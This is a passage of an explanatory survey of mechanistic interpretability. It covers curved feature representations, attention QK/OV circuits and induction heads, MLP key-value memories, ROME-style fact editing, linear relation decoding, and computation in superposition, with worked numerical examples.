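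Identifying the number doesn't require a curve, since points on a straight line that doesn't pass through zero would also work. The experiment used a very small model, but it shows that the two parts of a curved representation can have different functions. Other tasks may need the curve itself. For example, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes attention heads that twist a curve of character counts to determine where to break a line.

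### Whether curves refute the linear hypothesis

Much of the dispute comes from the word "linear". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researcher Chris Olah separates the claim that every feature is one-dimensional from the claim that features behave linearly. Features behave linearly if a model combines them by adding their vectors and makes a feature stronger by lengthening its vector. Olah considers this second claim the more important one. The circles for days contradict the first claim but fit the second, because each day can have its own ray from zero and the model can add the result to other features. Engels and colleagues agree, and propose that an activation is a sum of features with one or more dimensions each:

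h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Each matrix Vᵢ has one column for each dimension of its feature. An onion representation doesn't fit even this looser claim, because lengthening a symbol's vector changes the symbol's position in the sequence rather than its strength.

A circle can be described as two one-dimensional features with the values cos θ and sin θ, but this leaves out the fact that the two values always lie on a circle. Bhalla and colleagues argue that the distances between points on a curve also carry meaning, which a list of separate directions does not capture. Olah suggests that a single multidimensional feature is a more natural description when values between the named points are also represented. The positions of "very late on Monday" and "very early on Monday" in Mistral are evidence of such intermediate values.

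Any smooth curve looks straight close up, so adding a fixed vector can work for small changes even if the feature is curved. *How to track your tangent space* instead distinguishes linear features from circular ones by whether their vectors lie in the tangent space. The tangent space at an activation contains the directions in which it can change slightly and still be an activation that the model produces. When a linear feature gets stronger, its vector changes along its own direction, so the vector lies in its tangent space. On a circle around zero, the point (0.6, 0.8) can only move along (−0.8, 0.6) or back, at right angles to its vector. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore keep the linear features and remove the circles.

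This worked almost perfectly in a small network trained to add numbers modulo 53, which it did with circles, and to reconstruct a list of eight values. Given only the tangent part of the activation, the network could still reconstruct the list, but its addition fell to chance. Given only the remaining part, it could still add but reconstructed the list badly.

The paper then tested three language models with a tool that uses a fixed linear map to translate activations into tokens. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the tangent part alone did at least as well as the whole activation on all six sets of prompts. Arithmetic was an exception in the other two models. In OLMo-2 7B, the remaining part did better than the whole activation, and in LLaMA-3.2 3B, each part alone did worse than the whole. The paper concludes that most of the interpretable content is linear, but a linear map may read linear features better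 than nonlinear ones.

The projection also can't show that a feature is one-dimensional. If a circular feature varies in strength, its points form a cone, which extends outward along each point's vector as well as around the circle. Each vector therefore lies in the cone's tangent space at that point, as it would for a feature encoded as a single direction. The circles for days of the week in GPT-2 had this conical shape, so the projection would keep part of them even though they need more than one dimension.

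## How attention weights select and move information

An attention head has four weight matrices, but they affect the model only through two products. The QK matrix sets where the head attends, and the OV matrix sets what it copies.

### The QK and OV matrices

Let xᵢ be the residual stream vector at the position that is attending, and xⱼ the vector at that position or an earlier one. The query is W_Q xᵢ and the key is W_K xⱼ, so their dot product is

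score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

The QK matrix is W_Qᵀ W_K. If the softmax of the scaled scores gives position j the weight Aᵢⱼ, the head adds this vector to the residual stream at i:

output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

The OV matrix is W_O W_V. Elhage and colleagues stress that the QK and OV matrices have separate functions. If two later positions give the same weight to "baseball", they receive the same vector from it, regardless of what produced that weight.

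The QK and OV matrices are large, but each responds to few directions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and heads of size 128, the QK matrix has almost 17 million entries, yet the attention score it computes depends on at most 128 directions at each of the two positions. The OV matrix can copy at most 128 dimensions of information.

### A head that copies the next token

Suppose a model reads "Aunt Sally met Aunt" and should predict "Sally". Its vocabulary is just "Aunt", "Sally" and "met", and its residual stream has nine numbers. Three identify the current token, three identify the previous token, and three hold the scores for the next token, which start at zero. The first six numbers are:

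| Position | Token | Current token | Previous token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aunt | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | Sally | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | met | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 4 | Aunt | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

W_Q multiplies the current-token numbers by 5 to form the query, and W_K copies the previous-token numbers to form the key. At position 4 the query is (5, 0, 0), and its dot products with the four keys are 0, 5, 0 and 0. Without the scaling, the softmax gives a weight of about 0.98 to "Sally" and 0.007 to each of the others.

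W_V selects the current-token numbers, so the weighted average is about (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). W_O adds this to the next-token scores, and "Sally" becomes the top prediction. The head copies "Sally" because the key at that position encodes the previous token, "Aunt", while the value encodes the current token.

### Why angles between keys mean nothing by themselves

The earlier example doubled one entry of every query and halved the same entry of every key. More generally, for any invertible matrix Λ, we can replace W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with Λ⁻ᵀW_K without changing any attention score, because the two changes cancel in the QK matrix.

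For example, the query (2, 3) has scores of 2 and 3 with the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. One such change turns the query into (2, 1) and the keys into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which gives the same scores but puts the keys 45 degrees apart. W_V and W_O can also be changed together without affecting the head's output, so the angles between values are equally arbitrary.

Yao and colleagues prove that no replacement for the dot product would fix this. Doubling every key and halving every query would not change what the model computes, but it would quadruple any such product between two keys. Such changes preserve the set of residual stream directions that a head can read, so researchers can compare heads by those directions.

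Many current models use rotary position encoding, which makes the scores depend on distance. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Only the difference between the two angles affects the dot product, so the score becomes

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ R(j − i) W_K xⱼ

where R(j − i) rotates each pair by the key's angle minus the query's. A head therefore has a separate QK matrix for every distance, but still only one OV matrix.

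This lets a head easily attend to the previous token. Suppose one pair turns by 90 degrees per token, and the weights set the query 90 degrees behind the key before these rotations. The pair contributes nothing to the score at distance 0, the maximum at distance 1, nothing at distance 2 and a negative amount at distance 3. The pattern repeats every four tokens, but combining pairs that turn at different speeds can single out distance 1.

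Rotary encoding also restricts which changes to the queries and keys leave the model's output the same. In general, we can still rotate a pair of coordinates by the same angle in both, or stretch it in the queries and shrink it by the same factor in the keys. Each pair can have its own stretch factor, so the angles between keys are still arbitrary.

### Virtual weights and paths

Because layers communicate by adding to the residual stream, we can calculate how strongly any layer's output affects a later layer's input. If one layer writes with W_out and a later one reads with W_in, the product W_in W_out gives the direct connection between them, even with many layers in between. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of this product virtual weights. Some virtual weights are interference weights that do nothing useful.

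In a transformer without MLPs, the same multiplication can connect input tokens to output scores. Let tⱼ be a list with a 1 for the token at position j and zeros for the rest of the vocabulary. With W_E for the embedding matrix and W_U for the unembedding matrix, a one-layer model computes

scores at i = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_U W_Oʰ W_Vʰ W_E tⱼ

where h runs over the heads. (This ignores layer normalisation and position.) Each term is a path from a token to the output, either directly or through one head. If we hold the attention weights fixed, the scores are just a sum of these paths.

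Each head then amounts to two tables with a row and a column for every token. W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E shows which tokens attend to which, and W_U W_O W_V W_E shows which predictions an attended token promotes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so we can look up any entry but can't read the whole table.

The tables also explain some odd mistakes. A head may help predict both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" by attending from "in" or "at" back to "keep". But what it copies depends only on "keep", so it promotes both "mind" and "bay" in either case, which also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

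A second layer adds paths that go through two heads. With 12 heads per layer, there is one direct path, 24 paths through one head and 144 through two. A path through two heads works like a single head whose OV matrix is the product of the two heads' OV matrices. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token can together copy from two tokens back. When Elhage and colleagues removed all the two-head paths from a small model while holding its attention weights fixed, the loss hardly changed.

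The more important effect of first-layer heads in that model was to change the second-layer heads' queries or keys, and therefore where those heads attend. The sum over paths doesn't show this if we treat the attention weights as given, so we need to expand the attention scores separately.

MLPs limit the method because we can't multiply matrices through their nonlinearity, and they contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

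### The induction head, weight by weight

The head in the Aunt Sally example needed information at each position about the token before it. In a transformer, an earlier head can supply this information. Together, the two heads form the circuit that completes "Petunia Durs", and researchers call the second one an induction head.

The first-layer head attends to the previous position. Its W_V reads the token there, and its W_O writes the token's identity into a different subspace, the previous-token numbers in our example. In the second layer, W_Q reads the identity of the current token and W_K reads what the first head wrote. The relevant part of the second head's score is

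tᵢᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E tⱼ₋₁

where W_QK belongs to the second head and W_OV to the first. It compares the current token with the token before position j. For this to find matches, the table W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E needs large entries on its diagonal, where each token meets itself. The second head's own OV matrix must then make the token it attends to more likely.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* from July 2025, Olah describes the same circuit in terms of features. The first head turns a feature X into prev(X), which means "the previous token was X". The induction head matches X with prev(X), and its OV matrix turns the feature Y at the matching position into say(Y), which promotes Y as the next token.

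Tables with billions of entries are too large to read, so Elhage and colleagues tested them with eigenvalues. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M if Mv = λv, and λ is its eigenvalue. In a table from tokens to predictions, a positive eigenvalue roughly means that tokens in a group make tokens in the same group more likely to be predicted. A random matrix has about as many negative as positive eigenvalues. In the two-layer model, the eigenvalues of every induction head were overwhelmingly positive for both matching and copying.

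Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but don't prove it. The matrix with rows (3, 2.5) and (−1.5, −1) has eigenvalues 0.5 and 1.5, yet its second diagonal entry is negative, so the second token makes itself less likely. In a separate test that supports the account, the heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where statistics about which words usually follow each other don't help.

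Elhage and colleagues later corrected their description of how the heads connect. A software bug had hidden some of the connections, and two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Induction heads can work differently in other models. In GPT-2, there is evidence that an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and copies its position. The induction head's query matrix then shifts that position forward by one. This only works in models that, like GPT-2, have position information in the residual stream.

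### How much induction heads explain

Language models predict text better when they have more preceding text, and they can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Both abilities are called in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads account for most of it. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

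In models with at least two layers, this improvement rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (units of log probability) after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which can't combine heads from two layers, showed neither change. Olsson and colleagues then modified the architecture so that each key could mix the current token with the previous one. With this modification, one-layer models improved in the same way, and deeper models improved earlier.

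Removing induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations for their largest models and relied mainly on correlations. They warned that the abrupt change might be when models learn to combine layers in general, with induction heads as only one result. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that copied repeated text but could also match words across languages, which made a broader role for such heads plausible.

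Later work supports a narrower role for induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, 2025) compared them with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a prompt demonstrates. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts for a task and inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

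They tested 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. In models above 1 billion, removing induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads lowered accuracy on few-example tasks no more than removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads lowered it substantially. For the loss measure Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. Much of the disagreement therefore came from measuring two different abilities.

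Many function vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction might be a step toward the function vector mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested whether that step is necessary in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). They trained a 1-billion-parameter model but left out the loss on every token that completed a repeat of an earlier pair, which excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. The model was 66% less accurate than a normally trained one at continuing repeated random sequences. Leaving out the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens did not impair copying.

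The model could still learn tasks that require new answers, such as giving "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing Greece with Athens and China with Beijing. Its average accuracy on 34 such tasks was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When the examples never included the correct answer, it scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. Some weaker induction heads formed and might still help, and the main results come from one training run per method. But learning tasks from examples evidently doesn't require strong induction heads or the abrupt change in training.

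### Explaining attention with pairs of features

In larger models, a head may match something more abstract than a token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain a head's scores using the features found by sparse autoencoders. If feature f has strength a_f and write direction v_f at the query position, and feature g has strength b_g and write direction v_g at the key position, then

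score = Σ_f Σ_g a_f b_g (v_fᵀ W_QK v_g) + remaining terms

If two features have strengths 2 and 3 and the product in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The remaining terms come from constant offsets and from whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Sorting the pairs by the size of their contributions shows which ones mattered most. A similar calculation with the OV matrix shows how much each head contributed to carrying a feature from one position to another.

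Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", and the model completed the second mention with "Sue". As in the simple circuit, "Mary" on the query side matched "token after Mary" on the key side. A feature for names of aunts and uncles on the query side also matched the same feature on the key side. When they removed aunt and uncle name features from the key side of the important heads in a similar prompt about Aunt Sally, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

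A later article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an induction head that matches rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", and the match involves a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line.

Kamath and colleagues also used the method to find an unexpected mechanism in Haiku, which answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention scores of one group of heads and lowered those of another, while "red" and "banana" did the opposite. The OV matrices of the first group wrote a feature for plausible properties, and those of the second wrote one for conflicting statements. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the color of bananas and compares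 it with the one in the question. The same heads also helped distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

The explanation covers scores, but the softmax makes each position's attention weight depend on the other positions' scores too. A score of 5 gets almost all the attention if the others are 0 and very little if one of them is 10. To explain why a head attended to one word, researchers may also need to know why the other words scored lower, and they still have to look for that by hand. The examples also leave out the effect of position, which would matter if a text mentioned several aunts.

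The autoencoder's errors sometimes hide parts of the model's computation. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the method showed that heads attended to a "correct answer" feature on 1945, but errors obscured much of how the model had computed that feature. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) avoids a large dictionary and instead looks for small interpretable subspaces of the queries and keys themselves.

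Finally, a single head is often too small a unit to study alone. In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to edit roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, probably because later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending. When the researchers froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits to get the same effect.

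## How MLP weights detect patterns and store facts

Attention brings information to a position, and the MLP layer then works on whatever has arrived there. Neuron by neuron, the MLP's output is

MLP(h) = Σᵢ σ(wᵢ · h + bᵢ) vᵢ + b₂

where neuron i has the read direction wᵢ (row i of W₁), the offset bᵢ and the write direction vᵢ (column i of W₂). With a ReLU, a more negative offset makes the neuron respond only to closer matches.

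### Keys and values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) calls wᵢ a key and vᵢ a value. It proposes that each key detects a pattern in the text so far, and its value promotes the tokens likely to follow that pattern. An MLP layer then resembles an attention head whose keys and values are fixed weights, except that it has no softmax, so a strong match with one key doesn't reduce the weight on the others.

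"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested whether MLP neurons detect recognizable patterns in text, using ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students examined the 25 training fragments that activated each neuron most. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, which suggests that many of the neurons were polysemantic. In lower layers, the fragments often shared a last word, such as "substitutes". In upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

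The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the output embedding matrix to find the token it promotes most, then checked whether that token followed the fragment that activated the neuron most. On this strict test, the tokens almost never matched in the first ten layers and matched at most 3.5% of the time in the upper ones, though that is far above chance (0.0004%). Neurons also work in large groups. On a typical input, 10–50% of a layer's neurons were active, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single value.

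Most newer models use gated MLP layers, which Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, write as

MLP(x) = B((Ax) ⊙ σ(Gx))

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each neuron now has two read directions, one from A and one from G. Suppose these are (1, −1) and (1, 1), x is (1, 3) and σ is a ReLU. The first reading is −2 and the second is 4, so the neuron's activation is −8. In the ungated example at the start, the ReLU turned the same −2 into zero. A gated neuron can therefore subtract its write direction as well as add it, and the texts with its highest activations show only half of what it does.

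### From the Space Needle to Seattle

A model that reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" should predict "Seattle". To do so, it has to combine the landmark with the relation that "is in downtown" expresses.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to find where in the model the subject, such as "The Space Needle", affects the answer. They ran the model once normally and once with random noise added to the subject's embeddings, then repeated the noisy run while restoring selected activations to their normal values. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention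 outputs.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the rest of the path in the same model and in GPT-J. In their account, early MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name. Attention then moves information about the relation to the final position, where attention heads in later layers use it to extract the right attribute from the subject's representation.

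"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" translated the vector at the subject's last token into vocabulary tokens and measured what share of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose to almost 50% in the upper layers. Zeroing the outputs of early MLP layers at that position reduced the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. This is causal evidence that early MLP layers add information about the subject to the vector, although the translation into tokens is only approximate.

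There is also causal evidence that the relation and the subject reach the final position separately. Blocking that position's attention to the relation words lowered the probability of the correct answer by 35–45%, and blocking its attention to the subject in later layers lowered it by up to 60%.

The evidence that heads fetch the answer itself is partly correlational. For 68.2% of prompts, the attention output in at least one layer had the model's answer as its top token. But when Geva and colleagues gave the heads subject vectors from early layers, these matches became up to 50% less common, so the heads seem to depend on the enrichment.

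The weights that link the landmark to its city are harder to identify. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example in which a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge activates neurons in an MLP, and the second matrix adds associated facts. But attention weights can store such links too. In 30.2% of the matches in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head's OV matrix mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that GPT models rely mainly on early MLP layers for facts, whereas Qwen-based models rely more on early attention layers.

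### Rewriting a fact with a rank-one update

If an MLP layer stores a fact, changing the layer's weights should change that fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME, a method that edits only W₂ in one middle layer. They treat the whole vector k of neuron activations as the key and W₂k as the value the layer retrieves, rather than assigning each fact to one neuron.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first find its key, k\*. They run the model on random snippets of text that end with "Space Needle" and average the neuron activations at the last token. They then search for a value v\* that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the subject otherwise stays the same. With W for W₂, the new matrix is

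Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The update has rank one because it reads a single direction, C⁻¹k\*, and writes a single direction, Λ. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C measures how strongly the neurons activate, separately and together, on Wikipedia text, and using it in the update changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

For example, suppose the layer has two neurons and k\* is (1, 1). The first neuron is often active on other text and the second rarely is, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edit then changes the layer's output for a key (k₁, k₂) by 0.2k₁ + 0.8k₂ times the intended change. This is the full change for the Space Needle's key, (1, 1), and a fifth of it for a text with the key (1, 0). Without C, the output for that text would change by half the intended amount.

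Meng and colleagues tested edits that each inserted one false statement to which the model initially gave a low probability. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that should not change, the correct answer was still more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did as well on the original prompts but scored only 87.9% on rephrased ones and 40.4% on similar subjects. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician", but it described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer both before and after the edit.

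The edits work in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's city doesn't change the model's answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark. Changing that answer requires a separate edit. ROME also edits only one fact at a time, but a successor, MEMIT, can edit up to 10,000, as *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) reports.

### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

On average, ROME's edits generalized best in the middle layers, where causal tracing also found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that those layers store the facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether, for individual facts, the layers with the largest tracing effects are also the best ones to edit.

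"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts in GPT-J to locate them, then edited each one at several layers. At layer 6, where this model is usually edited, edit success had a −0.13 correlation with the tracing effect, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet editing other layers still changed them.

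ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at nearly every layer, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for rephrased prompts, similar subjects and a second dataset. Hase and colleagues then tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the correct answer from a noisy input, a task that closely resembles causal tracing. Across all the variants and editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

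They suggest this happens because information accumulates over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They still think causal tracing is informative about where the facts appear in activations. But a successful edit shows only that a layer can supply a fact after someone changes its weights, not that it supplied the old fact.

### One neuron per person, or facts spread across a layer

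Newer work supports both compact and distributed storage, but for different things. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or organization across different prompts. For 200 well-known entities in Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the best candidate neurons were in the first six layers.

Multiplying the activation of the Obama neuron by −3 reduced a measure of the model's recall about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Similar edits had a selective effect for 131 of the 200 entities. In another test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector for entities and activated one entity's neuron. The correct answer appeared among the top five tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated the wrong neuron. The 63.3% figure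 is probably optimistic, because they used only questions that the model could answer with the name present and tuned the activation strength for each entity. The causal evidence was weaker in the other six models.

The same neuron responded to misspellings and to names in other languages, so it probably identifies the entity and gives later layers access to its facts. It need not store all those facts itself. Garcia and colleagues argue that storing each fact in its own neuron would be too inefficient to explain how much language models know. They study a Hebbian memory, which stores all its pairs of keys and values in one matrix:

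W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by k₁ gives v₁ scaled by k₁ · k₁, plus interference from every other value, scaled by the dot product of its key with k₁. If the keys overlap only slightly, the correct value still has the highest score. Its score must also be well above the others, because attention supplies a slightly inaccurate key.

Garcia and colleagues turn this into a gated MLP by choosing A and G at random and building B from the resulting neuron activations. With P parameters, the layer can store a number of facts proportional to P / log P, which is the best possible rate. To store the same number of facts, an earlier construction needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as their best version. They could also edit facts almost perfectly by replacing the whole MLP, while other methods scored as low as about 30% when 10% of the facts changed. These results show that a layer can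 store facts this efficiently by spreading them over its neurons, but they don't show that training a language model produces the same arrangement.

In some networks, the MLP hardly stores any facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) studies small transformers that store a subject's attributes added together in its embedding. The MLP selects the attribute needed to answer the question. After the researchers replaced all the facts with new random ones and set the embeddings to match, the unchanged MLP still retrieved many of the new facts. When they instead fixed the embeddings at random values during training, the attention and MLP weights had to store the facts.

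### Relations as linear maps

Once the early layers have enriched the subject's vector, retrieving an attribute can be surprisingly simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, developed the linear maps that Merullo and colleagues later compared with training data. For each relation, they approximate the model's final vector F(s) from the subject's middle-layer vector s:

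F(s) ≈ βWs + b

W is the average Jacobian over eight examples. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how each output number responds to a small change in each input number. W tends to underestimate the changes in the output, so a constant β greater than 1 corrects for this.

For 48% of the 47 relations tested in GPT-J, the map predicted the same first token as the full model for more than half of the subjects. It did much worse when applied to the subject's initial embedding, so the enrichment in early layers matters. For the relation between a company and its CEO, no linear method agreed with the model more than 6% of the time, even though GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. The maps failed most often when the answers were names of people or companies.

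The maps can also recover facts that the model doesn't state. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as the claim that England's capital is Oslo. The model's top prediction was correct 2% of the time, but a map applied to the last mention of the subject gave the correct top prediction 54% of the time.

The differences between relations persist in newer models. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found that the linear maps matched OLMo-3-7B 87.5% of the time for countries' capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. The researchers could partly predict such differences without using the relation. They used the neutral prompt "X is known for" to estimate which tokens the subject's vector promotes, then checked how highly the answer to each question ranked. Across 28 relations, this ranking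 correlated at 0.74 with the accuracy of the linear maps. A relation therefore tends to look linear if its answer is already prominent in the subject's vector.

A name's gender is an exception, because it is easy to decode even though nobody is known for it, probably because there are so few possible answers. Testing only the first token also makes some relations look easier to decode than they are. When asked where people studied, OLMo gave "University" as the first token for 54 of 91 people, and a map can match that token without identifying any particular university.

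Linear maps can still find better directions than an ordinary classifier. In the experiments on hierarchies by Sakata and colleagues, directions from relation maps identified the right parent in Llama 3.1 8B 20 percentage points more often than directions from a linear classifier, and edits along the relation-map directions worked 21 points more often.

### Reading an MLP without running it on text

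All the methods so far depend on running the model on chosen texts, which may miss some of what a layer can do. Ordinary MLPs are hard to analyze from their weights alone because of the nonlinearity. A bilinear layer removes σ from the gated layer, leaving B((Ax) ⊙ (Gx)). To see what makes its output extend along a chosen direction u, we can write the dot product of u with the output as

xᵀQx = λ₁(q₁ · x)² + λ₂(q₂ · x)² + …

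Q is a symmetric matrix calculated from u and the weights, and the q's and λ's are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. For example, a neuron with read directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂². The eigenvectors are (1, 0), which raises the output, and (0, 1), which lowers it.

This decomposition is exact and needs no data. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) used it to extract features from bilinear layers, and found the features easier to interpret when the layers were trained with noise or a penalty on large weights. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) found a low-rank structure in layers trained on various tasks, so a few eigenvectors can capture much of what a layer does. Bilinear layers perform only slightly worse in language models than SwiGLU, a common gated layer, but the method doesn't apply exactly to existing models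 that use SwiGLU. The eigenvectors of Q can always be chosen at right angles to each other, whereas features in superposition overlap, so an eigenvector may mix several features.

For an existing model, researchers can train a transcoder. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, show that it can also count as a way of splitting weight matrices into parts. If feature j in an earlier layer has activation zⱼ and write direction dⱼ, its direct contribution to a later feature with read direction eᵢ is

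zⱼ (dⱼ · eᵢ)

Only zⱼ depends on the text. The dot product is a virtual weight that we can calculate in advance.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses these virtual weights in WeightLens, a method that describes a feature without needing a dataset or a language model to write the description. WeightLens takes the dot product of the feature's read direction with every token embedding and with the write directions of features in earlier layers. Most of these dot products are noise, so it keeps only the unusually large ones. The candidates are the tokens that match directly and the tokens that describe the matching earlier features. WeightLens then runs the model on each candidate and discards any that don't activate the feature. It can also multiply the feature's write direction by the unembedding matrix to find which tokens the feature promotes, but it has no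 comparable check for those.

For features that respond to particular tokens, the descriptions were at least as good as those from existing activation-based methods. But the transcoder still has to be trained on activations from text, and it only approximates the original MLP. WeightLens also can't give a stable description of a feature that depends on context, such as one that responds only when a text mentions someone again. For those features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a companion method, CircuitLens, which runs the model on text and traces which earlier tokens activated the feature through attention.

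## Computing with features that share neurons

An MLP layer doesn't only pass features on. It also computes new ones, such as a feature for text that is both in French and about cooking. If x₁ and x₂ are 1 when the two input features are present and 0 otherwise, a single neuron can compute their AND:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The AND of two features is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and a typical MLP layer has only tens of thousands of neurons, too few to give each pair its own. A layer performs computation in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons by letting the functions share them.

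### Every AND from random connections

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) design a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features, a task they call universal AND. Each neuron connects to each input feature with a small probability. Its weight is 1 for the features it connects to and 0 for the rest, and its offset is −1, so it becomes active when at least two of its features are present. We can read the AND of two features by averaging the activations of all the neurons that connect to both.

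Suppose there are 100,000 neurons and p is 0.02. Then about 40 neurons connect to both "French" and "cooking". If the text has only these two features, all 40 have an activation of 1, so their average is exactly right.

Errors come from the other features in the text. Suppose the text contains five features. If French and cooking are among them, each of the other three raises about 2% of the 40 neurons by 1, so the average is about 1.06 instead of 1. If French is present without cooking, each of the other four does the same, and the average is about 0.08 when it should be 0. If neither is present, a neuron becomes active only if it connects to at least two of the five, so the average is about 0.004. A cutoff at 0.5 would usually give the right answer in all these cases. With 10,000 input features, the same neurons could compute almost 50 million ANDs.

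The method depends on sparsity. If 200 features were present, French without cooking would give a reading of about 4.

These figures are averages, and an unlucky pair might share very few neurons. Hänni and colleagues prove that on the order of (log⁸ m)/ε² neurons are enough to keep every error below ε, for m input features and a fixed number of present features. This number grows very slowly with m, but it is too large to guide the size of a practical layer. For a million features, Shi and colleagues put log⁸ m alone at about 25 billion.

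### Rounding away the errors

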